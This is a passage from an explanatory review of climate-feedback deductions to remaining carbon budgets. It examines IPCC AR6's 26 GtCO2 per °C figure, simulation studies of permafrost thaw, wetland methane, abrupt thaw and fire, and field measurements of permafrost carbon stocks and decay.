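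The IPCC gives two subtotals: an increase in the budget of 30 ± 27 PgC per degree from all the non-CO2 feedbacks, and a reduction of 21 ± 12 PgC per degree from permafrost. Permafrost methane seems to be in both, so adding them would count it twice. Using only the CO2 from permafrost, 18 PgC, avoids this and leads to the published answer. In GtCO2 per degree of further warming, the steps are:

| Step | Change in the budget | Running total |
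|---|---|---|
| CO2 from permafrost | −66 | −66 |
| Methane and nitrous oxide from natural sources, including permafrost | −40 | −106 |
| Aerosols and atmospheric chemistry | +150 | +44 |
| Move ozone and methane lifetime to the non-CO2 term | −70 | −26 |

The last row removes the two cooling feedbacks that AR6 counts in the non-CO2 term. The IPCC's published totals imply a combined value of 70 GtCO2 for the two.

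Before that last step, the running total is positive, so on the IPCC's central estimates the missing feedbacks together would slightly increase the budget. The headline figure is a deduction only because that step moves part of the cooling into another term of the equation. The move does not change the final budget, provided that the emulator gives the two feedbacks the same strength as the synthesis does.

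In the same sum, a large permafrost feedback becomes a small deduction because other feedbacks offset most of it. The IPCC's range for permafrost, including both CO2 and methane, is 14 to 175 GtCO2 per degree, with a central value of 77. Other natural sources of methane and nitrous oxide add about 29, for a total of 106. The remaining aerosol and chemistry feedbacks offset 80 of that, leaving 26. With the other values unchanged, the missing feedbacks would increase the budget by 37 GtCO2 per degree if permafrost were at the bottom of its range, and reduce it by 124 if it were at the top.

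Cooling feedbacks explain only part of the drop in the deduction for the 1.5°C limit, from 100 GtCO2 in SR1.5 to 11 GtCO2 in AR6. Without them, AR6's rate would be 106 GtCO2 per degree, which gives 46 GtCO2 over the 0.43°C of warming that remained and 159 GtCO2 over the full 1.5°C since the nineteenth century. Counting only further warming therefore matters about as much as including the cooling feedbacks.

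### Whether the feedbacks are independent

The IPCC calls the items in the deduction "independent Earth system feedbacks". This may mean only that they come from separate lines of evidence and are additional to what the models contain. But adding the feedbacks' strengths together also assumes that none of them affects another.

Some of the feedbacks clearly interact. Thawing ground subsides and fills with water, and the new ponds and wetlands emit methane. Thaw also affects nitrous oxide emissions, and the IPCC notes that the models behind its estimate for land omit potentially strong increases from thawing Arctic and boreal soils. More CO2 in the air makes plants grow faster, which gives wetland microbes more to feed on.

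For wetlands, the deduction uses 0.03 W/m² per °C, which covers the response to warming alone. The IPCC also reports results from models that combine the effects of warming and CO2, which range from 0.01 to 0.16. The top of that range would add about 95 GtCO2 per °C to the deduction at the conversion rate above, bringing it to roughly 120. The IPCC rated these results as limited evidence with low agreement, whereas studies of warming alone agreed well with each other. That is a fair reason to prefer 0.03 as a central value, but it leaves out an effect that will occur whenever CO2 is rising.

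The estimates also share sources. One study contributes to the averages for both wetland methane and nitrous oxide from land, and two contribute to both permafrost CO2 and permafrost methane. An error in one of those models would affect two entries. However, the IPCC took the aerosol and chemistry terms mostly from coordinated simulations with global Earth system models, and used a variety of simpler approaches for natural methane and nitrous oxide. Errors in the largest cooling term are therefore unlikely to be correlated with errors in the warming terms.

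Correlated errors would change the spread but not the central value. If a strong permafrost feedback tended to occur with weak aerosol cooling, the ±97 could grow to about ±130, and if it tended to occur with strong cooling, the spread could shrink to about ±40. Interactions between the processes themselves are a bigger concern because they can change the central value, and adding separate estimates, however carefully, will not reveal them.

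### Whether the response is a straight line

A rate per degree assumes that each further degree has the same effect as the one before. The IPCC justifies this on the grounds that large-scale feedbacks behave approximately this way, even though particular forests or stretches of tundra can change abruptly. It also cites a modelling study in which permafrost carbon increased warming per tonne of CO2 but left the relationship between cumulative emissions and warming linear during this century.

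Other papers describe permafrost differently. *Path-dependent reductions in CO2 emission budgets caused by permafrost carbon release* (2018), for example, calls thaw "a non-linear and tipping process". Both descriptions can be right, because sudden collapse in one valley does not make the global total much less linear if thousands of valleys collapse at different temperatures.

Delayed release is a more serious problem for the rate than sudden collapse. The IPCC applies its rate only to future warming, but much of the carbon in ground thawed by the first 1.07°C of warming is still in the soil and will escape over the coming decades. At 66 GtCO2 per degree, that past warming corresponds to about 70 GtCO2. The omission is smaller because some of this has already escaped, but even a third of the 70 GtCO2 would be about twice the entire AR6 deduction at 1.5°C.

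The slope also comes partly from studies of much hotter worlds than those the budget applies to. The studies of nitrous oxide from the ocean used the IPCC's highest emission scenario. The IPCC assessed the natural methane and nitrous oxide responses for the year 2100, so their slopes are averages over the century. An average over several degrees overstates a feedback's effect in the next half a degree if the feedback starts slowly and speeds up, and understates it if the feedback starts quickly and levels off.

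The IPCC estimated upper limits on the carbon that abrupt changes could release this century, to see how far they could disrupt the linear relationship. Dieback of the Amazon forest could release almost 200 PgC (730 GtCO2). Permafrost could release at most 240 PgC as CO2 (880 GtCO2), plus 5.3 billion tonnes of methane. Methane frozen in seabed sediments would probably add very little. Losses from the southern edge of the boreal forest could reach 27 PgC, but growth further north would roughly balance them.

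These are extreme cases. The Amazon figure assumes up to 4°C of warming in the tropics and no benefit to trees from extra CO2, and the IPCC called such outcomes very unlikely. It concluded with high confidence that abrupt changes are very likely to be small compared with the uncertainty about future human emissions. That comparison is less suitable for a carbon budget, where human emissions are the quantity to be chosen, than for a projection of the climate in 2100, where they are unknown. Someone deciding how to divide 500 GtCO2 needs to compare a possible natural release with that total. For budgets, it is more reassuring that a world held near 1.5°C would not get hot enough for the largest releases.

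### A small difference between large numbers

The net deduction of 26 GtCO2 per °C is the difference between 106 for the warming feedbacks and 80 for the cooling ones. It would vanish if the cooling were a third stronger and double if the cooling were a third weaker. In the original unit, the deduction corresponds to about 0.035 W/m² per °C, while the 5–95% range for aerosols and chemistry, including the two feedbacks that the IPCC moved, is 0.42 wide.

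The 5–95% ranges for permafrost CO2 and for natural methane and nitrous oxide contain only positive values, so the direction of those feedbacks is fairly certain. The range for aerosols and chemistry runs from strong cooling to very slight warming. Most of the doubt about whether the missing feedbacks reduce the budget at all therefore comes from aerosols and chemistry.

The IPCC still had good reason to add up all the feedbacks. A budget for an even chance of staying within a temperature limit needs a central estimate of every effect. Leaving out the cooling processes because they are uncertain would have biased the result, just as leaving out permafrost biased the budgets in earlier reports. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, explains that the aim was to cover feedbacks that the budgets would otherwise miss, including "a host of other" processes besides permafrost.

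By that reasoning, though, the sum should also have included fire. The IPCC estimated fire's CO2 feedback at 0.01 to 0.06 W/m² per °C but left it out because the evidence was limited. It included permafrost methane, even though it rated that evidence as limited too, with low agreement. The middle of the fire range corresponds to about 26 GtCO2 per °C, so including it would have doubled the deduction. Some Earth system models already simulate fire, so adding the full amount could have counted part of it twice. Still, leaving fire out treats its feedback as zero, which is lower than either of the two studies behind the range would support.

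Adding the feedbacks together also hides asymmetry in their uncertainty. The range for permafrost CO2, 3 to 41 PgC per degree, extends further above its central value of 18 than below it, but the final figure, 26 ± 97 GtCO2, is symmetrical. Because each average gives every study equal weight, it partly depends on which research groups happened to publish. Another wetland study with a high value would raise the deduction even if nobody considered that study the best.

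More recent work suggests that individual processes could matter more than the synthesis allows. *Role of Earth system processes in the relationship between climate change* (2026) used the UK's Earth system model to test six processes, one at a time, and measured how much each changed TCRE:

| Process | Change in TCRE |
|---|---|
| Fire and its interaction with vegetation | +14.6% |
| Nitrogen shortage in plants | +9.7% |
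| Effect of scattered sunlight on plants | +8.5% |
| Methane from wetlands | +5.1% |
| Vegetation shifting as the climate changes | −1.5% |
| Vapours emitted by plants | −1.4% |

At AR6's central TCRE, a rise of 5.1% removes about 110 GtCO2 per degree from the budget. This is five times what the AR6 synthesis attributes to wetland methane, and close to the top of the range from models that combine warming with rising CO2. The fire result would be equivalent to about 280 GtCO2 per degree, compared with 7 to 44 in the range the IPCC left out. The cooling from plant vapours, which belongs to the aerosol and chemistry group, adds about 30 GtCO2 per degree to the budget.

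These percentages come from one model and should not simply be subtracted from AR6's budgets, because many of the models behind TCRE already include nitrogen shortage and some include fire. The study also tested each process separately, so it did not examine how they interact. But four of the six processes reduce the budget, and by much more than the other two increase it. For wetlands and fire at least, the study suggests a deduction larger than 26.

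### Using a figure with low confidence

The IPCC gives the same three reasons for its low confidence in the non-CO2 feedbacks and in the deduction. Models differ widely in how they represent the feedbacks, some of the processes are poorly understood, and there is too little evidence to estimate the strength of some known feedbacks.

A wide range such as ±97 accounts for disagreement between models and, to some extent, for poor understanding. It does not cover feedbacks that have no estimate, because they enter the sum as zero with no uncertainty. A cautious user therefore cannot rely on the published range to cover everything that might be missing.

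For a carbon budget with a 50% chance of staying within its temperature limit, 26 GtCO2 per degree is a defensible provisional value. Its second digit means little, and a future assessment could easily arrive at zero or 100 without contradicting the evidence from 2021. The net figure also includes cooling from aerosols and atmospheric chemistry, so 77 ± 44 GtCO2 per degree is the better figure for permafrost alone.

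The figure also applies only if it covers exactly the feedbacks that the models leave out. If the emulator used to estimate non-CO2 warming lacks the ozone and methane-lifetime feedbacks, the sum should include them, and it then adds 44 GtCO2 per degree to the budget instead of removing 26. If the models already simulate permafrost, the sum should exclude it to avoid counting it twice.

A smaller risk is copying the number from AR6 with the wrong unit. One passage mistakenly gives 26 ± 97 in billions of tonnes of carbon, which would make the deduction 3.7 times too large. The correct unit, GtCO2, appears a few pages later, where the chapter calculates the budget.

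## What simulations with the missing processes find

Researchers can run a climate model with and without a missing process and compare how much CO2 people could emit under the same temperature limit. The difference is the budget lost to that process. In the model, the oceans and plants absorb part of the extra carbon, and the extra warming causes further thaw. Adding up separately published feedback strengths can only approximate these interactions.

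For limits of 1.5°C and 2°C, the central results since 2015 range from about 20 to more than 400 GtCO2. Much of this range arises because the studies add different processes, stop counting in different years and define the budget differently.

### Ways to read a budget off a simulation

There are four main methods:

- Exceedance: researchers follow an emission scenario until the temperature first crosses the limit, and add up the emissions to that point.
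- Avoidance: they run many scenarios in which emissions peak and decline, record each one's highest temperature and highest emission total, and interpolate to find the total that just avoids crossing the limit.
- Prescribed temperature: they fix the path of global temperature in advance and run the model backwards to find the emissions that would produce it.
- Adaptive emissions: an algorithm adjusts emissions during the run to steer the temperature towards the limit.

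The exceedance method, which AR5's Working Group I used, misses later releases from thawed ground. *Path-dependent reductions in CO2 emission budgets caused by permafrost carbon release*, a 2018 study by Thomas Gasser and colleagues, applied the exceedance and avoidance methods to the same model. Permafrost reduced the avoidance budgets by 20% to 140% more than the exceedance budgets. But the avoidance method took 15,600 simulations, which is practical only with a simple, fast model.

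Some earlier studies estimated how much carbon permafrost would release by a chosen year and subtracted that amount from the budget, instead of using paired runs. Gasser and colleagues rejected this method because its result depends on an arbitrary date and it leaves out how the rest of the climate system responds.

### The first estimates

*Sensitivity of carbon budgets to permafrost carbon feedbacks* (MacDougall, Zickfeld and colleagues, 2015) reports a total budget of 1320 PgC for 2°C from a model driven by CO2 alone. Adding both permafrost carbon and non-CO2 warming reduced the budget to 810 PgC.

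Permafrost probably accounts for a minor part of that drop. In a low-emission scenario, permafrost in the model released 103 PgC by 2100. If that full amount were subtracted from the budget, it would explain about a fifth of the drop and reduce the 2°C budget by roughly a tenth.

Even a tenth was probably too much. Gasser and colleagues simulated a release of 27 PgC for the same scenario, with a range of 6 to 62. They attributed the gap to the older model's permafrost responding too strongly to Arctic warming, and found less bias in the updated version that MacDougall and Knutti (2016) described in *Projecting the release of carbon from permafrost soils*.

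Burke and colleagues (2017) gave the lowest estimate, a reduction of about 20 GtCO2 in the 1.5°C budget by 2100. In *Carbon budgets for 1.5 and 2 °C targets*, Comyn-Platt, Hayman and colleagues (2018) used the same land model, JULES, and found that permafrost removed 43 to 51 GtCO2. The two results are compatible. Comyn-Platt and colleagues set up JULES close to the upper extreme of the range that Burke and colleagues had explored, and estimated that the lower extreme would remove about half as much, 18 to 26 GtCO2.

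### Permafrost and wetlands together

Comyn-Platt and colleagues prescribed three temperature paths to 2100: one that levels off at 1.5°C, one that levels off at 2°C, and one that reaches 1.75°C before returning to 1.5°C. They then calculated the emissions each path allowed, setting the climate to behave like each of 34 larger models in turn.

Wetland methane removed more from the 1.5°C budget than permafrost did. In the simulations, warmer wetlands raised the concentration of methane in the air by 3% to 9% at 1.5°C. With the temperature fixed, more methane means the air can hold less CO2. Plants then get less CO2 fertilisation and grow less, and the ocean absorbs CO2 more slowly. The extra methane also forms ozone near the ground, which damages leaves. All of these effects reduce how much CO2 people can emit.

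UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Thawing permafrost and natural wetlands can make it more difficult*, a brief from the lead author's institute, estimates that the remaining carbon budget shrinks by a total of 116 GtCO2 for 1.5°C (range 90 to 131) and 163 GtCO2 for 2°C (122 to 189). The 1.5°C reduction is 12% of the study's budget. Wetland methane accounts for 7.4 percentage points of this, CO2 from permafrost for 4.5, and methane from permafrost for 0.1.

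The 180 GtCO2 in the final draft of the IPCC's 2018 chapter matches the results in *Permafrost and wetland emissions could cut 1.5C carbon budget ‘by five years’* (McSweeney, 2018), a Carbon Brief article from the week the paper came out. The article gives a 1.5°C budget of 720 to 929 GtCO2 from 2018 without the feedbacks and 533 to 753 GtCO2 with them, a reduction of 187 GtCO2 at the lower end and 176 at the upper end.

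The budgets without feedbacks are the same in both versions. The paper's text gives 227 to 283 PgC from 2015, or 832 to 1037 GtCO2. Subtracting about 110 GtCO2 for three years of emissions gives almost exactly McSweeney's range, and the same check works at 2°C. Only the runs with feedbacks differ, so the team most likely revised them after Carbon Brief and the IPCC's drafters had seen the earlier results. The figure of 116 agrees with the paper's text, so 180 is best treated as superseded.

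Permafrost thaw reduced the budget by almost the same amount at 1.5°C as at 2°C, even though considerably more ground thawed at 2°C. This is because the calculation stopped at 2100. By then, only 20% to 30% of the newly thawed carbon had reached the air, and the yearly loss was still rising although the temperature had levelled off. Most of the effect of the extra thaw at 2°C would come in the following century.

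### How overshoot increases the loss

Gasser and colleagues tested whether the amount by which permafrost reduces the carbon budget depends on the route to a temperature limit as well as on the limit itself. They used OSCAR, a compact Earth system model, and added a permafrost module tuned to reproduce four detailed land models. The table shows this reduction for each kind of route. The bracketed ranges run from the lowest to the highest result across the permafrost models and scenarios, so they have no probabilities attached.

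| Route | Off the 1.5°C budget, GtCO2 | Off the 2°C budget, GtCO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count stops when the limit is first crossed | 30 (10–120) | 60 (10–200) |
| Limit never crossed, all scenarios | 60 (10–180) | 100 (20–270) |
| Limit never crossed, no net CO2 removal | 90 (10–230) | 150 (30–340) |
| Limit crossed by 0.5°C, then regained | 130 (30–300) | 190 (50–400) |
| Limit crossed by 1°C, then regained | 210 (50–430) | 270 (70–530) |

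Net CO2 removal means taking more CO2 out of the air than people emit. It matters even if the temperature never crosses the limit, because it affects when warming peaks. Large-scale removal makes the temperature peak within a few years, so carbon released later from permafrost cannot raise the peak. Without removal, the peak depends on natural processes alone, and permafrost emissions can delay it by decades, during which thawed soil keeps adding carbon.

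If warming overshoots 1.5°C, peaks at 2°C and then returns to 1.5°C, permafrost reduces the net budget by 130 GtCO2. People can emit about 100 GtCO2 less before the peak. They also have to remove about 30 GtCO2 more to return to 1.5°C, because permafrost keeps emitting in the meantime. The total doesn't include the removal needed to stay at 1.5°C afterward.

Comyn-Platt and colleagues simulated a smaller overshoot, to 1.75°C and back, and found a similar split. Permafrost and wetlands together reduced allowable emissions before the mid-2050s by roughly 80 to 90 GtCO2 and added about 22 GtCO2 to the removal needed afterwards. The net reduction in the budget was close to that on the path without overshoot. This does not contradict Gasser and colleagues, because the overshoot was half the size of the smallest they simulated and the budget was counted only to 2100.

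Path dependence is a problem for any single deduction, including a rate per degree. Overshoot has also become harder to treat as a special case. According to JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026), a statement from a European research initiative, no currently assessed pathway stabilises warming at 1.5°C without first exceeding it, and the lowest peak is about 1.7°C. Interpolating between the 60 and 130 GtCO2 in the table gives a permafrost loss of roughly 90 GtCO2 for a path that peaks at 1.7°C and returns to 1.5°C, about 50% more than for a path that never exceeds 1.5°C.

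### A full Earth system model run to 2300

Gasser and colleagues used an emulation of permafrost. Georgievski and colleagues instead added frozen carbon to a full Earth system model, developed at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, and ran it to 2300. An algorithm called the Adaptive Emission Reduction Approach (AERA) set emissions to steer warming towards 2°C or 3°C.

Georgievski, Kleinen and colleagues (2024) report in *Permafrost thaw impact on remaining carbon budgets and emissions pathways* that permafrost reduced the remaining budget by 115 PgC (421 GtCO2) for 2°C and 156 PgC (572 GtCO2) for 3°C. These reductions are 13% and 11% of the budgets without permafrost. By 2300, thaw had made 122 PgC available for decay in the 2°C run and 229 PgC in the 3°C run. About three-quarters of this carbon reached the air as CO2.

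The reductions in the carbon budget differed from the amounts of carbon that permafrost emitted. At 2°C the budget fell by about 115 PgC while permafrost emitted only about 92 PgC, and at 3°C it fell by 156 PgC while permafrost emitted about 172 PgC. Some of the difference may be chance variation between runs, but the oceans, plants and other soils also absorb different amounts of carbon once permafrost is in the model, so simply subtracting permafrost emissions from the budget is unreliable.

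Permafrost thaw takes a larger share of the 2°C carbon budget when only this century is counted. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *How Permafrost Thaw Diminishes the Remaining Carbon Budget*, which describes the version of the study published in 2025, puts that share at 20%. Land and ocean sinks offset the extra carbon at first, but the emissions allowed with and without permafrost start to differ before mid-century.

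Part of that 20% may come from the timing of emissions cuts. AERA started cutting emissions earlier with permafrost in the model, and the run without it eventually required negative emissions to hold the temperature. A comparison that stops in 2100 therefore counts the early cuts in the permafrost run but may miss some of the later cuts in the other.

The 20% is also hard to convert into tonnes. The 13% loss by 2300 implies a budget without permafrost of more than 3200 GtCO2, almost three times the institute's current 2°C budget of 1110 GtCO2. Taking 20% of 1110 GtCO2 gives about 220 GtCO2, but that applies one model's percentage to a budget from another source.

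In the 2°C run, permafrost emitted an average of about 0.3 PgC (1.1 GtCO2) a year, which is under 3% of human emissions in 2025. But once human emissions are near zero, land and ocean sinks have to absorb this carbon, or people have to remove it, every year for centuries. Short bursts could reach about 5 PgC a year, half of present fossil fuel emissions.

The study's one clear advantage over the others is that its permafrost interacts with a complete simulated climate. Its main weakness is that it relies on a single model. It also covers only gradual thaw. Georgievski describes the losses as "not strikingly high, but they are not negligible either", and points out that sudden ground collapse could add to them.

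### Abrupt thaw and wildfire

In *Permafrost and wildfire carbon emissions indicate need for additional action*, Schädel, Gasser and colleagues (2026) added sudden collapse and northern wildfire to the gradual thaw that OSCAR already simulated. They left the 2018 gradual-thaw module unchanged and switched on the new processes one at a time.

The abrupt-thaw module divides ice-rich land into hillslopes, mineral lowlands and peaty lowlands. As the climate warms, more of each area passes from stable frozen ground to active collapse, and later to a stabilised state. Each state has its own emissions of CO2 and methane, taken from published measurements. The team subtracted the collapse that would happen without warming to count only the additional emissions.

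The fire module includes burning below the surface. Large models usually simulate the burning of trees and leaf litter, but as much as 80% to 90% of the carbon from northern fires comes from soil and roots. In OSCAR, the burned area increases linearly with global temperature, at a rate averaged from 38 projections in 12 publications. The module also includes the thaw that follows when fire removes the insulating layer above frozen ground, but this thaw contributed little compared with the burning itself.

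The budgets count from 2025 and use the avoidance method, with simulations to 2150. Figures after ± are one standard deviation:

| Process added | Off the 1.5°C budget, GtCO2 | Off the 2°C budget, GtCO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual thaw | 37 ± 30 | 83 ± 58 |
| Abrupt thaw | 35 ± 19 | 72 ± 24 |
| Burning soil and thaw after fire | 51 ± 23 | 103 ± 32 |
| All processes | 124 ± 62 | 258 ± 96 |

The losses total 25% of the 1.5°C budget and 17% of the 2°C budget. About 70% of the loss comes from abrupt thaw and fire, which AR6 left out of its deduction.

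These percentages compare a world with all the processes to one with no permafrost carbon. Landrigan, Imdieke and Pearson (2026) describe the loss as "an additional 25%" in *Permafrost Thaw and Wildfires Continue to Decrease the Remaining Carbon Budget*, a summary for the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative. That figure is correct relative to models without permafrost, but the IPCC's AR6 budgets already allow for gradual thaw, so it would be wrong to take a further 25% off them. To adjust those budgets, Schädel and colleagues count only abrupt thaw and fire, at 87 GtCO2 for 1.5°C and 175 GtCO2 for 2°C, which would reduce the budgets by 17% and 13% respectively.

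The new processes have smaller error bars than gradual thaw relative to their size, but this doesn't mean they are better understood. At 2°C, the spread is a third of the central value for abrupt thaw and 70% for gradual thaw. The spreads differ because the gradual-thaw figure draws on four land models with different structures, while the abrupt-thaw figure comes from varying the parameters of one model. Four independent models of abrupt thaw would probably give a wider spread.

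The results depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that abrupt thaw speeds up in step with gradual thaw, which Schädel and colleagues call a reasonable first step because the response of abrupt thaw to climate is poorly understood. The second is that burned area increases linearly with temperature, at the same rate across the whole north. *What changes for climate targets when permafrost emissions are included?*, a background article on the study, calls the assumptions conservative. Some are, such as the rule that a fire can set off new collapse only in the year after it burns, but the two main ones could be wrong in either direction.

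OSCAR also does not represent individual locations, so it cannot separate soil that thaws gradually from soil that collapses, and could in principle release the same carbon twice. But its gradual-thaw module starts with 389 to 691 PgC of frozen carbon, compared with an estimated 1035 PgC in the top three metres of permafrost soils, and collapse also reaches deeper layers. The new processes could therefore draw on carbon that the gradual-thaw module does not contain.

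The study's emission totals are much larger than its budget losses. In a low-emission scenario, the processes together release the equivalent of 387 GtCO2 between 2025 and 2100, compared with budget losses of 124 and 258 GtCO2. More than 65% of that release comes after 2050, and emissions after warming peaks cannot raise that peak. Converting methane to its CO2 equivalent also inflates the total. A tonne of methane emitted in 2050 counts as about 55 tonnes of CO2, and a tonne emitted in 2090 as about 96. OSCAR calculates the warming from methane directly, so the budget losses do not depend on this conversion and are the better guide.

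### The results side by side

The next table compares the studies with AR6's synthesis. The last column divides each loss by the warming remaining before the limit. For Comyn-Platt and colleagues, that warming is measured from the 2015 level, which they put at 0.89°C above pre-industrial. For the others, it is measured from AR6's 2010–2019 average, which leaves 0.43°C before 1.5°C and 0.93°C before 2°C. Where a cell has two values, the first is for the lower limit.

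| Source | Processes | Limit and end of count | Loss, GtCO2 | GtCO2 per °C of further warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR6 deduction | All missing feedbacks, including cooling | 1.5 and 2°C, 2100 | 11 and 24 | 26 ± 97 |
| AR6, permafrost only | Gradual thaw, CO2 and methane | 1.5 and 2°C, 2100 | 33 and 72 | 77 ± 44 |
| MacDougall and colleagues | Gradual thaw | 2°C | About 380, inferred from the release | Not comparable |
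| Burke and colleagues | Gradual thaw | 1.5°C, 2100 | About 20 | About 45 |
| Comyn-Platt and colleagues | Gradual thaw | 1.5 and 2°C, 2100 | 43 to 51 at both | About 75 and 44 |
| Comyn-Platt and colleagues | Gradual thaw and wetland methane | 1.5 and 2°C, 2100 | 116 and 163 | 190 and 147 |
| Gasser and colleagues | Gradual thaw, CO2 and methane | 1.5 and 2°C, limit never crossed | 60 and 100 | 140 and 108 |
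| Georgievski and colleagues | Gradual thaw, CO2 | 2°C, 2100 | About 220, if 20% of 1110 | About 240 |
| Georgievski and colleagues | Gradual thaw, CO2 | 2 and 3°C, 2300 | 421 and 572 | 453 and 296 |
| Schädel and colleagues | Gradual thaw | 1.5 and 2°C, limit never crossed | 37 and 83 | 86 and 89 |
| Schädel and colleagues | Gradual thaw, abrupt thaw and fire | 1.5 and 2°C, limit never crossed | 124 and 258 | 288 and 277 |
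| UK Earth system model, 2026 | Wetland methane | Change in TCRE | None given | About 110 |
| UK Earth system model, 2026 | Fire and vegetation | Change in TCRE | None given | About 280 |

The rates per degree depend on the starting point, especially at 1.5°C. Measured from the 1.37°C of warming reached in 2025, the full result from Schädel and colleagues would be more than 900 GtCO2 per degree instead of 288, although the loss in tonnes would be the same. The rates from Gasser and colleagues are also a little high, because their budgets start in the nineteenth century and so include some thaw that has already happened.

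For gradual thaw alone, most of the simulations agree with AR6's permafrost estimate of 14 to 175 GtCO2 per degree. Only the estimate from Georgievski and colleagues is clearly above that range. Because some of the studies share models, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent studies would be. Burke and Comyn-Platt both used JULES, and two of the four land models that OSCAR imitates are versions of JULES. The two OSCAR studies also share a permafrost module.

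The choice of land model also helps explain the high result from Hamburg. Schädel and colleagues found that, of the four models they emulated, JSBACH, the land component of the Max Planck Institute's Earth system model, led to the largest budget losses. In the 2018 OSCAR study, which used the same method throughout, the 1.5°C result ranged from 10 to 180 GtCO2 depending on the permafrost model and scenario, so a single model's result is a poor guide to the middle of the range.

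The estimated release also depends, to a lesser extent, on the year in which the count stops. In the low-emission scenario that Gasser and colleagues ran, permafrost had released 99 GtCO2 by 2100 and 172 GtCO2 by 2300, an increase of about three-quarters. Estimates for 2300 diverge much more in hotter worlds. MacDougall (2021) cites a model comparison in which permafrost lost between 74 and 652 PgC by that year under high emissions.

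Percentages also depend on the size of the budget before the deduction. The 116 GtCO2 from Comyn-Platt and colleagues is 12% of their 1.5°C budget but would be 23% of AR6's 500 GtCO2. Comyn-Platt told McSweeney that JULES tends to simulate large carbon uptake by land, which makes the starting budget bigger. Schädel and colleagues' 25% is a share of about 500 GtCO2 from 2025, but the Global Carbon Budget 2024, which they cite, gives only 305 GtCO2 from the same date. It is therefore safer to apply one study's deduction to another study's budget in tonnes than as a percentage.

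The studies treat methane from permafrost very differently. In simulations by Comyn-Platt and colleagues, 0.15% to 0.59% of the released carbon was methane. Gasser and colleagues assumed 2.3% and found that doubling this share roughly doubled methane's contribution to the loss. Georgievski and colleagues reported the release as CO2. In the abrupt-thaw module of Schädel and colleagues, methane makes up 75% to 88% of emissions in CO2-equivalent terms, because collapsed ground is often waterlogged.

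This difference probably explains part of the large disagreement about thaw lakes and collapse. In a rough test, Comyn-Platt and colleagues doubled the area of wetlands in permafrost regions over the century, which removed only another 3 to 9 GtCO2 from the budget. They considered even this too high, because waterlogged soil also releases less CO2. In the 2026 study, abrupt thaw removed 35 GtCO2 at 1.5°C. The two studies tested different things, since the first left out eroding hillslopes and deep carbon, but the gap shows how much the deduction depends on where the water goes.

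Wetlands outside the permafrost region are another reason to expect a larger deduction. Comyn-Platt and colleagues' wetland results correspond to 73 to 154 GtCO2 per degree at 1.5°C, and the UK Earth system model gave about 110 in 2026, while AR6 used about 21. The two simulations are not fully independent, because both use the JULES land model. They also include knock-on effects, such as weaker carbon uptake, that AR6's conversion from methane to CO2 may not fully capture.

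None of these results can be compared directly with AR6's 26 GtCO2 per degree, because that net figure includes cooling feedbacks that a simulation adding only permafrost does not test. The 124 GtCO2 from Schädel and colleagues is eleven times AR6's net deduction at 1.5°C, but less than four times its permafrost entry of 33 GtCO2. That entry is close to the 37 GtCO2 that Schädel and colleagues found for gradual thaw.

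A fairer way to combine the two is to keep AR6's net figure and add only what it left out. Woodwell Climate Research Center, where Schädel and several co-authors work, identifies abrupt thaw and the interaction of fire with permafrost as the main omissions in its *Review of permafrost science in IPCC’s AR6 WG1*. Adding the 87 GtCO2 for these processes to AR6's 11 gives a deduction of about 98 GtCO2 at 1.5°C, almost the same as the IPCC's flat 100 from 2018. At 2°C, adding 175 to AR6's 24 gives about 200 GtCO2.

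Even that sum combines a complete estimate with a partial one, the fire term. OSCAR takes aerosols and land-surface brightness from the emission scenario, so its extra fires add carbon to the air but no smoke, and they don't expose brighter, snow-covered ground where forest has burned. Smoke and snow both reflect sunlight, so including them would probably make the fire term smaller.

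## What field and laboratory measurements show

Measurements offer a check on the simulations that depends less on climate models. Researchers have drilled into frozen ground to measure how much carbon it holds, thawed samples to see how quickly microbes break that carbon down, and monitored the carbon that northern landscapes exchange with the air. None of this measures the feedback deduction directly, because the deduction depends on the extra carbon that warming releases by a given date, while an instrument on the tundra records the present exchange from all causes.

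### How much carbon the ground holds

To estimate the stock, field teams dig pits or drill cores, dry and weigh each layer, and measure what fraction of it is carbon. For each layer:

Carbon per square metre = thickness × dry density × carbon fraction × (1 − share of the volume that is stones or ice wedges)

A one-metre layer of soil with a density of 1000 kg per cubic metre, 3% carbon, and stones and ice filling a fifth of its volume holds 24 kg of carbon per square metre, or 24 PgC across a million square kilometres. Researchers average the carbon per square metre for each soil type and multiply it by the mapped area of that type.

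Permafrost soils on land hold 1330 to 1580 PgC, according to figures collected in *Nitrogen Redox Controls on Greenhouse Gas Production in Yedoma Taliks*. About a quarter of this is in yedoma, a silty, ice-rich deposit from the last ice age that covers only 4% to 7% of the permafrost region. The total is about 1.5 to 1.8 times the roughly 900 PgC now in the atmosphere. News reports often make this comparison, but Mogensen (2026), in *Earth’s permafrost could soon release hidden ‘deep carbon,’ supercharging warming*, gives about double, and Caruso (2026), in *Más de 40 mil cráteres y un suelo que ya expulsa carbono*, gives triple.

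A 2014 inventory by Gustaf Hugelius and colleagues put the carbon stock of the permafrost region at about 1300 PgC, of which only about 800 was permanently frozen. Most of the rest was in the active layer, the surface soil that thaws every summer. That carbon is already exposed to decay, so new thaw can add less than the total suggests.

Estimates of the deepest carbon are the least certain because few cores reach it. Xi, Ciais and colleagues (2025), in *Representing high-latitude deep carbon in the pre-industrial state*, cite an estimate, extrapolated from field measurements, of about 600 PgC in deep yedoma and peatlands combined. Klein, Imdieke and Pearson (2026), in *Carbon and Nitrogen Release Due to Melting Permafrost in Arctic River Deltas*, describe Arctic river deltas as another important store that earlier work overlooked.

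The usual totals also count only organic carbon. *Permafrost siderite reveals a hidden climate-sensitive inorganic carbon reservoir* (2026) reports an iron carbonate mineral in permafrost that is absent from the active layer above, which suggests that thaw destroys it. If it weathers quickly, it could add about 10% to organic carbon losses over the next half-century, but nobody yet knows how widespread it is.

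### How quickly thawed soil decays

In an incubation experiment, researchers thaw a soil sample, seal it in a jar at a constant temperature and measure the gas that microbes give off. In 2014 Christina Schädel and colleagues pooled results for 121 samples from 23 northern ecosystems, all kept in air for more than a year. They fitted a model with three pools of carbon:

Share of carbon left after t years = f₁e^(−t/τ₁) + f₂e^(−t/τ₂) + f₃e^(−t/τ₃)

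Each f is a pool's share of the carbon, and each τ is that pool's turnover time. At 5°C the fast pool typically turned over in less than a year, the slow pool in 5 to 15 years, and the passive pool in more than 500. The fast pool held less than 5% of the carbon.

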